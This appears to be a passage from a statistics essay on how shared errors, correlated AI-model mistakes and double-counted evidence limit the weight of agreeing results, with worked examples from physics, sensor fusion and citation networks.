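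Real studies sometimes miss true effects, and this changes the picture in a surprising way. Let w be the probability that a sound study comes out positive when the claim is true, and suppose that the flaw is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio becomes

(s + (1 − s)wᵏ) / (s + (1 − s)fᵏ).

With w = 0.8 and the other numbers as before, the ratio peaks at 9.3 after three positive studies, then falls to 7.2 after five and 3.0 after ten. Ten sound studies would all succeed only 11% of the time even if the claim were true, so a long unbroken run of successes increasingly suggests the flaw. Gunn and colleagues find the same effect in police line-ups. In their example, a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if innocent, but 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless. Starting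 from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and drops to 59% with ten. They also cite an ancient Jewish rule that a defendant went free if all the judges condemned him.

A negative result can therefore strengthen a case. Four positive studies and one negative rule out a flaw that makes every study positive, so the likelihood ratio is 64, compared with 7.2 for five positives. If the flaw produces positives only 90% of the time, the mixed record is still stronger evidence, with a ratio of 18 compared with 11. Excessive agreement can thus be a sign that some premise is wrong, but it doesn't identify which one, and it is no sign at all when sound studies would nearly always agree anyway.

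### Millikan's oil drops

Repeated measurements of the electron's charge once agreed on a wrong value because they shared a premise. In 1913 the physicist Robert Millikan published a value based on 58 charged oil drops. He timed each drop as it fell through air and as an electric field pulled it upwards, then calculated its charge from the two speeds. The calculation requires the viscosity of air, which determines how strongly air resists the drop, and he used the same viscosity figure for every drop.

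In 1913 Millikan reported the electron's charge as 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, with a stated uncertainty of about 0.2%. In 1917 he reported the same value from a new determination, with half the uncertainty. Today's value is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹, about 0.6% higher. That difference is about three times the uncertainty stated in 1913 and six times the one stated in 1917, so repeating the work had made the wrong value look more certain.

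The main error was in the viscosity. The calculated charge varies as the viscosity to the power 1.5, so a viscosity value 0.4% too low makes the charge 0.6% too low, and Millikan's value for the charge was too low by about that much. The error shifted the result for every drop in the same proportion, so the results still agreed with each other. Using four times as many drops would have halved the random error but left the 0.6% error unchanged. A reader in 1917 who allowed even a 2% chance of a viscosity error this large should have capped the likelihood ratio at 50, however many drops Millikan measured.

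Around 1930 physicists determined the electron's charge by a method that did not involve air. They measured the wavelengths of X-rays with finely ruled gratings, used the X-rays to find the spacing of atoms in crystals, and from this calculated the number of atoms in a mole. Experiments with electric currents in solutions had already established the total charge of a mole of electrons. Dividing that charge by the number of atoms in a mole gave a charge near 1.60 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs for a single electron. New measurements of the viscosity of air in the 1930s confirmed the source of the discrepancy.

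### Do varied methods solve the problem?

Researchers can raise the ceiling by using different methods, as the X-ray physicists did, but methods that look different can still share a flaw. If each of two methods has a separate 5% chance of a flaw that makes all its studies positive, each has a ceiling of 20, and together they can reach 400. If there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that affects both, the ceiling for the pair drops to 1/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025), or about 80, and adding more methods that share this flaw cannot raise it above 100.

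Equipment of different designs can still fail together if it shares a part. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee in 1998, electric and steam-driven backup feedwater pumps both failed because of their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. The NRC handbook advises analysts to treat such cases as an uncertainty in the result rather than model them explicitly, because there is too little data.

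In philosophy, the variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) showed that the thesis has exceptions. In the paper's model, an instrument is perfectly reliable with probability r. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which gives a positive report with probability a whether or not the hypothesis is true. The paper compared two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two independent instruments. Two instruments give more support only if (1 − a)(1 − r) is less than ½.

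In one of their examples, r and a are both 0.2 and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. Two positive reports from a single instrument raise that probability to 80%, while reports from two instruments raise it only to 77%. A randomizer that seldom gives positive reports would very rarely give two in a row, so the probability that the single instrument is reliable rises from 20% to 38% after one report and to 76% after two. With two instruments, each has only one report of its own as evidence that it is reliable.

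This exception holds only if the instrument is more likely to be unreliable than reliable and broken instruments behave randomly. A false premise like Millikan's viscosity value biases every result in the same direction, so repetition does not restore trust in the premise. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) replaces the randomizer with a systematically biased source, and the variety-of-evidence thesis then holds when fully independent sources are compared with fully dependent ones. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau and Grenier) proves the same for a richer model in which studies test consequences of a hypothesis.

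Their model has a different exception, concerning what the studies test. Suppose a source is 75% likely to be reliable and has about an 8% chance of being biased towards positive reports. The hypothesis starts at 50%, and each consequence occurs a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. One positive report raises the hypothesis to 79%. A second positive report from the same source about the same consequence leaves it there, because a source that is either perfect or completely biased would always repeat its first report. A second positive report about a different consequence lowers the hypothesis to 67%. Both consequences would rarely occur together even if the hypothesis were true, so bias becomes the more likely explanation, and the probability of bias rises from 39% to 67%. Testing more consequences with the same suspect instrument is therefore a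 poor way to vary the evidence.

There is more dispute about partial independence, which is usual in research. Claveau found that a small step towards independence can reduce confirmation. In that model, this happens only when sources have at most an 18% chance of being reliable, but Claveau and Grenier found cases numerically at every level of reliability when the studies test different consequences. Such cases make up about 12% of the combinations of settings they examined, but this doesn't measure how often they occur in practice. In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, Landes (2021) objects to Claveau's measure of partial independence and argues that the thesis escapes this counterexample under a better measure. Claveau and Grenier still keep the thesis as a rule of thumb.

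Other models also have exceptions to the variety of evidence thesis, though some are very small. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, model biased studies whose results still depend on the truth. Suppose that an unbiased study detects a real effect 80% of the time and has a 5% false-positive rate, for a likelihood ratio of 16, while a biased study always detects a real effect. A biased study's false-positive rate should be at least as high as an unbiased study's. Repeating one design then beats using two only if the biased study's false-positive rate is between 5% and 6.25%, where its likelihood ratio exceeds 16. If the rate is 5% and half of all designs are biased, two positive results give a ratio of 328 from one design and 324 from two, a difference so small that few people would base a research strategy on it. Landes and Destercke (2025),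 in *On the Value of Varied Evidence for Imprecise Probabilities*, show that the thesis can also fail when people give ranges of probability instead of single numbers.

Theoretical models raise a more serious difficulty, because researchers often vary everything except the premise in doubt. In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen discusses a classic result from ecology, that a poison that kills predators and prey in proportion to their numbers leaves more prey and fewer predators. Modellers first derived this result by assuming that prey cannot hide, then derived it again for prey that can. Lehtinen argues that the second derivation should make people more confident that the result comes from the models' shared assumption that prey increase the growth of the predator population while predators reduce the growth of the prey population. Critics reply that a derivation is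 a logical truth and so cannot count as new evidence. Lehtinen tries to answer them by dropping the usual assumption that reasoners already know every logical consequence of what they believe. On either view, evidence that real predators and prey fit the models' shared assumption has to come from observing the animals, and a hundred more models built on that assumption would add none.

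## How many independent results a set of agreeing results is worth

Ten studies that share some of their error are usually worth more than one study but less than ten independent ones. The effective number of results in a set is the number of independent results that would carry the same information. Its formula comes from how fast the error of an average shrinks as results are added.

### The effective number

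Suppose that n teams estimate the same quantity, and that nobody's method runs high or low on average. Each error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is then made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

An average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

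m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

and this m is the effective number. For 100 results with a correlation of 0.2 it is 100/20.8, or 4.8. As n grows it approaches 1/ρ, so no quantity of such results is worth more than 5.

The limit exists because each error has a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a separate part. Averaging cancels the separate parts but not the shared part. If 100 independent estimates are each typically off by 10 units, their average is typically off by about 1 unit. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.2, the average is typically off by about 4.6 units.

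| Correlation | 10 results are worth | 100 results are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A correlation of ρ = 0.01 between any two laboratories would be hard to notice, but it makes 100 results worth only about 50 independent ones. The limit of 1/ρ applies to the precision of an average and is different from the 1/s ceiling on a likelihood ratio.

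### What an average correlation can hide

Correlations between real results are rarely all equal. If the estimates are equally precise, the mean correlation still gives the right effective number for a plain average, but a plain average may be a poor way to combine them. If nine of ten results come from copies of one dataset, with a correlation of 1, and the tenth is independent, the mean correlation is 0.8. The effective number is 1.2, because a plain average gives the nine copies 90% of the weight. Treating the nine as a single result with half the weight raises the effective number to 2.

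Correlations between pairs also miss dependence that appears only in groups of three or more. Suppose that three laboratories are each wrong half the time and the number of wrong laboratories is always odd. There are four equally likely outcomes: only the first is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three. Any two laboratories are then both wrong a quarter of the time, as if they were independent, so every correlation is zero and the effective number is 3. But all three are also wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as under independence. If the number of wrong laboratories is always even instead, the correlations are still zero, but all three are never wrong together.

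Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the general result that with three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often every model fails at once. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. A simpler statistical model, fitted to the average correlation, was accurate for pairs of models but too low by a factor of 2.5 for the full pool. Chen's explanation has the same form as the beta-factor model, in that every model fails on a few problems and the models fail separately on the rest. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, but the low end of its 95% interval, 3.0%, is still above the predicted 2.3%.

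### Majority votes

When a question has a yes-or-no answer, people often combine results by counting votes instead of averaging. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 covers the ideal case, in which the votes are independent and every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority then becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101.

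Correlated votes can reverse this. Suppose that 60% of questions are easy and every voter gets them right, while the other 40% are misleading and each voter has only a 45% chance of getting them right. A single voter is right 78% of the time. But the majority of a large group is usually wrong on the misleading questions, so a majority vote of 101 voters is right about 66% of the time, and this falls towards 60% as the group grows. Votes on any one question are independent, but two voters' answers have a correlation of about 0.42 across all questions because the same questions are misleading for everyone.

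Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann later proved a jury theorem for voters who are independent only given the problem in front of them. They assume that voters face misleading problems less often than helpful ones of the same strength. Larger groups are then still more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off below certainty.

The effective number offers a guarantee that does not depend on the pattern of the correlations. Let every voter be right with probability p. The share of correct votes then averages p and has variance V = p(1 − p)/m, where m is the effective number. The majority fails only if this share drops to one half or less, and a standard inequality caps the probability of that at V/(V + (p − ½)²). The cap is below a single voter's error rate whenever

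m > (p / (p − ½))².

The political scientist Krishna Ladha published an equivalent condition in 1992. If voters are right 80% of the time, the effective number m must exceed 7.1, which in a large group means an average correlation below 0.14. If they are right 60% of the time, m must exceed 36, and even if they are almost never wrong, it must exceed 4. Groups that don't meet the condition may still vote well, but an effective number of 2 or 3 never guarantees that the majority is right more often than one of its members.

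### When unanimity lowers confidence

Gunn and colleagues' analysis of police line-ups shows how much the effective number can mislead when all the witnesses agree. Witnesses at unbiased line-ups pick a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, based on experiments with staged crimes. In the 1% of line-ups that are biased, both rates are 90%.

Imagine a million line-ups, half of them with a guilty suspect. The table counts those in which every witness picks the suspect.

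| Line-ups left | After 3 witnesses | After 10 witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, suspect guilty | 69,601 | 716 |
| Fair, suspect innocent | 1,173 | 0 |
| Biased, suspect guilty | 3,645 | 1,743 |
| Biased, suspect innocent | 3,645 | 1,743 |
| Share with a guilty suspect | 94% | 59% |

Most line-ups in which all ten witnesses pick the suspect are biased. The probability of guilt would be 79% with a single witness, which is higher than with ten who agree. If only seven of the ten pick the suspect, the probability is 99.5%.

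The correlation between witnesses is at most 0.05, so by the formula ten witnesses are worth seven independent ones. That figure is correct for the precision of an average over many line-ups, but it is badly wrong for a unanimous verdict, because the rare biased line-ups are concentrated among the unanimous ones.

When bias is rarer, the probability of guilt starts to fall only after more witnesses agree. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at 99.7% with five witnesses, and ten are still less convincing than three. The result depends more on the assumption that a biased line-up carries no information than on how rare bias is. Gunn and colleagues show this with the example of a Roman pot that a laboratory tests repeatedly for a trace element found in British clay. If a contaminated pot still tests positive slightly more often when it is British, confidence that the pot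 is British falls and then climbs again towards certainty, because with enough results even the weaker test can establish where the pot was made.

### Correlated errors between AI models

AI models are convenient for measuring correlated error because researchers can give thousands of questions to dozens of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 of them. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models from a group of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second set, mostly with ten options, 349 models agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more, even after an adjustment for having the same developer. These are agreement rates, so they cannot be used in the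 formula for the effective number. The chance figures also assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, but exam writers try to make some of them tempting.

Later studies measured the correlations. Two looked at AI judges, which are models that grade answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine judges from seven model families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges pick the better of two responses, and compared small open models with some of the most capable commercial ones.

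In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), 15 open models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly, with errors measured in powers of ten. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models for the probabilities of 568 events, taken from a forecasting site, whose outcomes were already known. Fortuna and Bertalanič's last two effective numbers, and Spiro's, come from putting the measured correlations into the formula.

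| Study | Results compared | Mean correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges built from 5 small models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 judges from 7 model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
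| Spiro | 3 forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

All of these are below 4, so no panel's majority is guaranteed to beat a single member. Kohli's panel scored 72.0%, while its best judge scored 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns scored about 94%. When all nine judges gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. A second calculation, which does not assume equal correlations, gave almost the same effective number.

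A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. Hossain and colleagues' three leading models averaged 92% accuracy, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak judges had a much higher effective number, 3.8, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time.

In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, each model's answers to a question scatter almost independently around its average answer. The scatter is small, but the average is often far from the truth, and all copies of the model share that error. Teams of 30 copies therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, while answers with the same error sizes but no consistent direction would have reduced it by 74–79%. Similarly, measuring more oil drops could not correct Millikan's value for the viscosity of air. Letting the copies debate for three rounds reduced their disagreement by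 93% but left the shared error nearly unchanged. The models were small, and the strongest commercial models may have less shared error.

Spiro's 0.77 is harder to interpret because every forecaster's error includes the same luck. The error here is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose two forecasters predict the toss of a fair coin, and each says 50% plus some independent noise of about 10 percentage points. The correlation between their errors is 0.96, even though they share no mistake. The 0.77 correctly implies that averaging the three models will do little to bring forecasts closer to outcomes, but it is weak evidence that the models share a misconception. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from other work, not from the same 568 questions.

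In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on a benchmark of 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843 and the best single model 0.905. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The average model scored 0.75, so the vote was a clear improvement for anyone who did not know beforehand which model was best, and the paper's conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. Independent voters of that average quality would have scored about 0.98, and shared errors account for the gap between that score and the actual vote.

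If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively know the answers. Chen found a similar effect of guessing with 79 graduate-level science questions. For each question in multiple-choice form, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options and asked for a written answer, all the models failed on 10 of the 79.

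A common remedy is to use models from different companies, and the evidence for it is mixed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. Joint false acceptances fell from 9.8% to 8.9% under that method and rose slightly under a second. The formula shows why the gain is small. If both models accept 20% of false claims, that drop in correlation lowers the joint rate from 9.8% to 8.2%, while keeping the old correlation and reducing each error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. Swapping in a less accurate model for variety can therefore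 easily raise the joint rate overall.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Two models with nothing in common will still fail together on hard questions, and both will be marked wrong for correct answers when the answer key is wrong. Either effect could produce the correlations above without any shared flaw in training.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested the first possibility on the question sets that Kim and colleagues used. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure does not account for question difficulty. Jo and colleagues used a model in which the chance of a right answer depends on both the AI system's ability and the question's difficulty. Under this model, most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative.

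That is not conclusive, because the difficulty ratings came from the same models' answers. If every model shares a misconception, the questions it affects will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 income-prediction programs of one type, which seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone but visibly correlated when other types were added to the analysis. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any correlation. In one of the two question sets, the models clustered more by developer and model family than by subject skill, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some real similarity remained. They could not tell whether any remained in the other set.

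How much the cause of the correlation matters depends on how the number is used. Someone deciding whether to trust nine agreeing judges on a question of unknown difficulty needs the full correlation, because all nine can get a hard question wrong whatever the reason. The cause matters when deciding whether to pay for a tenth judge with different training, since different training may not help with a question that is hard for everyone.

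Several studies try to separate question difficulty from other causes of correlated errors. Kohli shuffled the judges' errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar degree. This left an average correlation of only 0.06, compared with the observed 0.39, but questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for AI models. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how well the small models did on each question, and the correlation between leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the models' shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and different models' average errors on each question were still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Spiro checked whether the models had already seen the outcomes, but did not separate the possible causes of the correlation.

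Answer keys have received less attention. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key, and removing these changed the models' average errors by only about 5%. Manrique and colleagues examined their ten hardest questions and found one with a contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)", and others that relied on a document the models never received. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found that 81% of the benchmark items flagged by a statistical method had wrong or subjective labels, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag.

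If even a few per cent of the labels in the answer key are wrong, the errors of accurate models can look much more correlated than they are. Suppose that the key is wrong on 4% of two-option questions and that models make their real errors independently. Two models that are truly wrong 4% of the time will both disagree with the key on nearly all the mislabelled questions, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46. The correlation is only 0.015 for two models that are truly wrong 35% of the time, and 0.08 for one of each kind. On one dataset, Hossain and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.4 between leading models, 0.2 between small ones and 0.07 across the two groups. Wrong labels could therefore account for much of the correlation between the leading models there, but not for the correlation between the small ones. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to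 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they ran that test on the small models, where this calculation also predicts little effect. If mislabelled questions do explain part of the figure for the leading models, their agreement is worth more than an effective number of 1.4 suggests.

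## Counting the same evidence more than once

Two results with a correlation of 1 provide only as much evidence as one. The simplest case is a single result that arrives by two routes. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which weighs evidence about whether AI systems are conscious, uses this example to explain double counting, the mistake of treating evidence already used as if it were new. Two different newspapers that relied on one wire report would provide more evidence than two copies of the same paper, but less than two papers with their own reporters.

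When people count the same evidence twice, the evidence may be good and only its weight wrong. This differs from a shared false premise, such as Millikan's wrong value for the viscosity of air. Correcting the weight requires no new experiment, but it requires knowing where each report came from.

### An echo between two stations

Engineers who work on sensor networks call this problem data incest. Suppose stations A and B each measure a ship's position along a line, with independent errors of variance 1. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance, and combining independent estimates adds their precisions.

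1. A sends its measurement to B.
2. B averages the two measurements. The precisions add up to 2, so B correctly reports a variance of 1/2.
3. B sends the average back, and A combines it with its own measurement as if the average were new. The precisions now add up to 3, so A reports a variance of 1/3.

Nobody has made a third measurement, so the best possible variance is still 1/2. A's estimate gives A's measurement twice the weight of B's, so its true variance is slightly higher, at (2² + 1²)/3², or 5/9. If the stations keep exchanging estimates, A's reported variance shrinks towards zero while the true variance barely changes.

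| Round trips | Copies of A's measurement | Copies of B's measurement | Variance A reports | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 10,946 | 6,765 | 0.00006 | 0.53 |

After ten round trips, A's typical error is about 97 times as large as the one it reports.

The effect can be worse for a yes-or-no question. Suppose that A's evidence favours a claim with a likelihood ratio of 3, and B's evidence counts against it equally strongly. The two cancel, so someone who began at even odds should stay there. Because A sends the first message, however, the exchange always contains more copies of A's evidence than of B's. A reaches odds of 3 to 1 after one round trip, 9 to 1 after two and 243 to 1 after three. By then B has reached 27 to 1 in favour of the claim, although B's own evidence was against it.

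Evidence can also be double-counted without returning to its source. *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the target-tracking software Stone Soup, describes a central station that receives data from two others. Because the network forms a triangle, one sensor's data reaches the central station both directly and through the third station, which makes the central station's estimate overconfident.

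### Subtract, trace or assume the worst

The most direct remedy is to subtract what the stations already share. Dagan and Ahmed (2021), in *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion*, describe the channel filter, which keeps a record of the information that has passed over the link between two stations. The receiver adds an incoming message to its own information and subtracts the record. In the example, A's own precision is 1, B's message has a precision of 2, and the link has already carried 1, so the result is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, as it should be. For probability distributions in general, the rule is

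combined belief ∝ (A's belief × B's belief) / (belief based on what they share).

The channel filter gives the best possible estimate if the network has no loops, stations send every update without delay and process messages one at a time, and the system is linear with normally distributed noise. It fails when the network has loops because each link's record covers only that link. Suppose A sends its measurement to B, B sends the combined estimate to C, and C adds its own measurement and sends the result to A. The link between C and A has no record of what A sent to B, so A subtracts nothing, counts its own measurement twice, and arrives at a precision of 4 from three measurements.

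Alternatively, each message can carry its provenance, a list of the measurements behind it. This works in networks with loops, but Dagan and Ahmed warn that it can be cumbersome and impractical in large ones. The list also may not be enough to recover the best estimate. Suppose there are three independent measurements, each with variance 1, and a station receives the average of measurements 1 and 2 and the average of measurements 2 and 3. The lists show that measurement 2 appears twice, but the station can't calculate the plain average of all three without at least one of the original values. It can still average the two messages and report the correct variance of 3/8, instead of the 1/4 it would get by treating them as independent. With the original values it could reach 1/3.

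In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a rule for stations that know nothing about what they share. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead of their sum. For estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, it gives

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × (ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂),

where the user chooses ω between 0 and 1, usually to make the new variance P as small as possible. For estimates of several quantities at once, covariance matrices replace the variances.

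The rule is safe because the weights ω and 1 − ω add up to 1, so information that both estimates contain counts only once in total. If both variances are 1 and the errors have correlation ρ, the true variance of x is

ω² + (1 − ω)² + 2ω(1 − ω)ρ.

This equals 1 when ρ is 1 and is never larger for any other correlation, so the reported variance of 1 never understates the uncertainty. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) explains that the guarantee holds for any correlation, as long as neither original estimate understates its own uncertainty.

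Covariance intersection gains safety by giving up precision. Two independent estimates of variance 1 justify a combined variance of 1/2, but the method gives 1, which is half the precision. If the variances are 1 and 4, it uses only the first estimate. For a single quantity, it never gives a smaller variance than the better of its two inputs. The combined estimate can be better than its stated variance implies. With equal variances and ω = ½, it is the same plain average one would use for errors known to be independent.

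The rule does much better when each estimate is precise where the other is not. Suppose that one station locates a ship with variance 1 from east to west and 100 from north to south, and another does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.98 in each direction. That is twice the variance we could claim if the errors were independent, but far less than 100.

Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the tightest possible guarantee for two estimates when their correlation is completely unknown, though this is not always true for three or more. Even partial knowledge of the correlation helps. For example, if two estimates of variance 1 have a correlation of at most 0.5, their average has a variance of at most 0.75. Some of the precision is therefore lost because the correlation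 was not measured, as *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) points out.

### When people share conclusions instead of evidence

People can double-count evidence in the same way. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (Krishnamurthy and Hoiles, 2015) gives the example of a customer who rates a restaurant as excellent. A second customer, influenced by the rating, visits and also rates it highly. The first customer sees the new rating, takes it as confirmation and enters another good one. The first visit has now influenced the first customer's second rating twice, through memory and through the second customer's rating.

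Earlier, Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, had worked out when it is possible to remove this kind of double counting exactly. They work with logarithms of beliefs, so combining independent evidence means adding. In one example, customers 1 and 2 rate a restaurant separately, customers 3 and 4 have each seen both ratings, and customer 5 wants to use everything the other four know. Adding the beliefs of 3 and 4 counts the evidence from 1 and 2 twice, so customer 5 needs

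belief 3 + belief 4 − belief 1 − belief 2.

Exact removal is possible only if everyone whose belief gets a nonzero weight in this calculation has a direct link to whoever combines the beliefs. Customer 5, for example, cannot do it without seeing customer 2's contribution. The network can contain the kind of loops that make the channel filter fail, but somebody has to know its full layout. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy assume that an administrator knows it and do not consider cases where the administrator does not.

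Someone writing a literature review is often in customer 5's position, because two earlier reviews may draw on the same experiments. Combining the reviews correctly means going back to those experiments. If a review does not say which studies it used, or one of them is unavailable, its readers cannot subtract the shared evidence exactly.

### How a claim gained authority without new data

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced a medical claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the literature. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. Greenberg found 242 English-language papers in PubMed that discussed the claim. He built a network from their statements about it and the 675 citations attached to those statements,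 with papers as points and citations as links.

Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636. Supportive citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to another, grew 777-fold to 220,553. The main experiments on both sides had appeared before this growth. One review article with no original data lay on 63% of the paths, and four reviews from a single research group lay on 95%. The four most authoritative experimental papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other.

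The number of citation paths exaggerates the problem. Paths multiply whenever reviews cite other reviews, as in a stack of diamonds, so a well-supported claim could show similar growth. Readers also don't treat each path as a separate experiment. The stronger evidence against the claim's authority is that much of its apparent support traced back to only a few experiments.

Citations were also biased against contrary results. Six of the ten experimental papers that Greenberg compared weakened or contradicted the claim, but they received only 6% of the 214 citations to the ten. Three of the six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. When Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical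 evidence, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too. Counting each supportive experiment only once would not have added the neglected results to the evidence.

The same method showed a similar pattern in research on surgery for colorectal cancer that has spread to the lungs. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 follow-up studies whose authors cited one another heavily, while an article questioning the surgery received only two citations.

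Sometimes a chain of citations has no evidence at its end. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) examined the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. In a collection of 3,693 documents, about 80% of the citation paths for the first claim and 60% for the second ended at a document that gave no data or source for the figure, or did not contain it. The figures may still be roughly right, because both fall within the ranges that Puy and colleagues calculated from the available datasets, which were 18–50% for crops, using wheat and maize, and 45–90% for water. But thousands of repetitions had made the figures look far more certain than the data allow.

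### Reviews that include the same studies

Medical researchers have a routine way to look for double counting in umbrella reviews, which are reviews of other reviews. Three reviews that reach the same conclusion may look like three confirmations when they have pooled many of the same trials. The corrected covered area, which Pieper and colleagues proposed in 2014, measures this overlap. As *Effectiveness of lasers in managing dentine hypersensitivity*, an umbrella review, sets it out, the formula is

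(N − r) / (rc − r),

where c is the number of reviews, r is the number of different studies in them, and N is the total number of times that those studies appear. The numerator counts the repeat appearances, and the denominator is the number of repeats there would be if every review included every study. An overlap of up to 5% counts as slight, and anything above 15% as very high.

Suppose that three reviews cover 20 studies, with eight studies in all three reviews and the other twelve in one each. The studies appear 36 times, so 16 of the 40 possible repeat appearances occur, an overlap of 40%. If the studies independently measure the same effect, each with variance 1, pooling all 36 appearances as if they were independent gives a reported variance of 1/36. The true variance of that pooled estimate is about 1/15, compared with 1/20 for an average that counts each study once. As with the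 two stations, the repeated counting makes the estimate slightly less precise and the reported variance much too small.

*eHealth and Web-Based Interventions for Informal Carers of People With Dementia* notes that a single large review can hide the overlap. If two reviews cover the same ten studies, their overlap is 100%. Adding a third review with 90 different studies lowers the figure to 10/200, or 5%, which counts as slight even though the first two reviews still cover identical studies. Comparing reviews in pairs avoids this problem. *The physical activity paradox and all-cause mortality* compares them this way and, when overlap exceeds 10%, repeats the analysis without the most overlapping review. Its overlap figures are approximate because they come from the reviews' methods sections instead of complete lists of studies.

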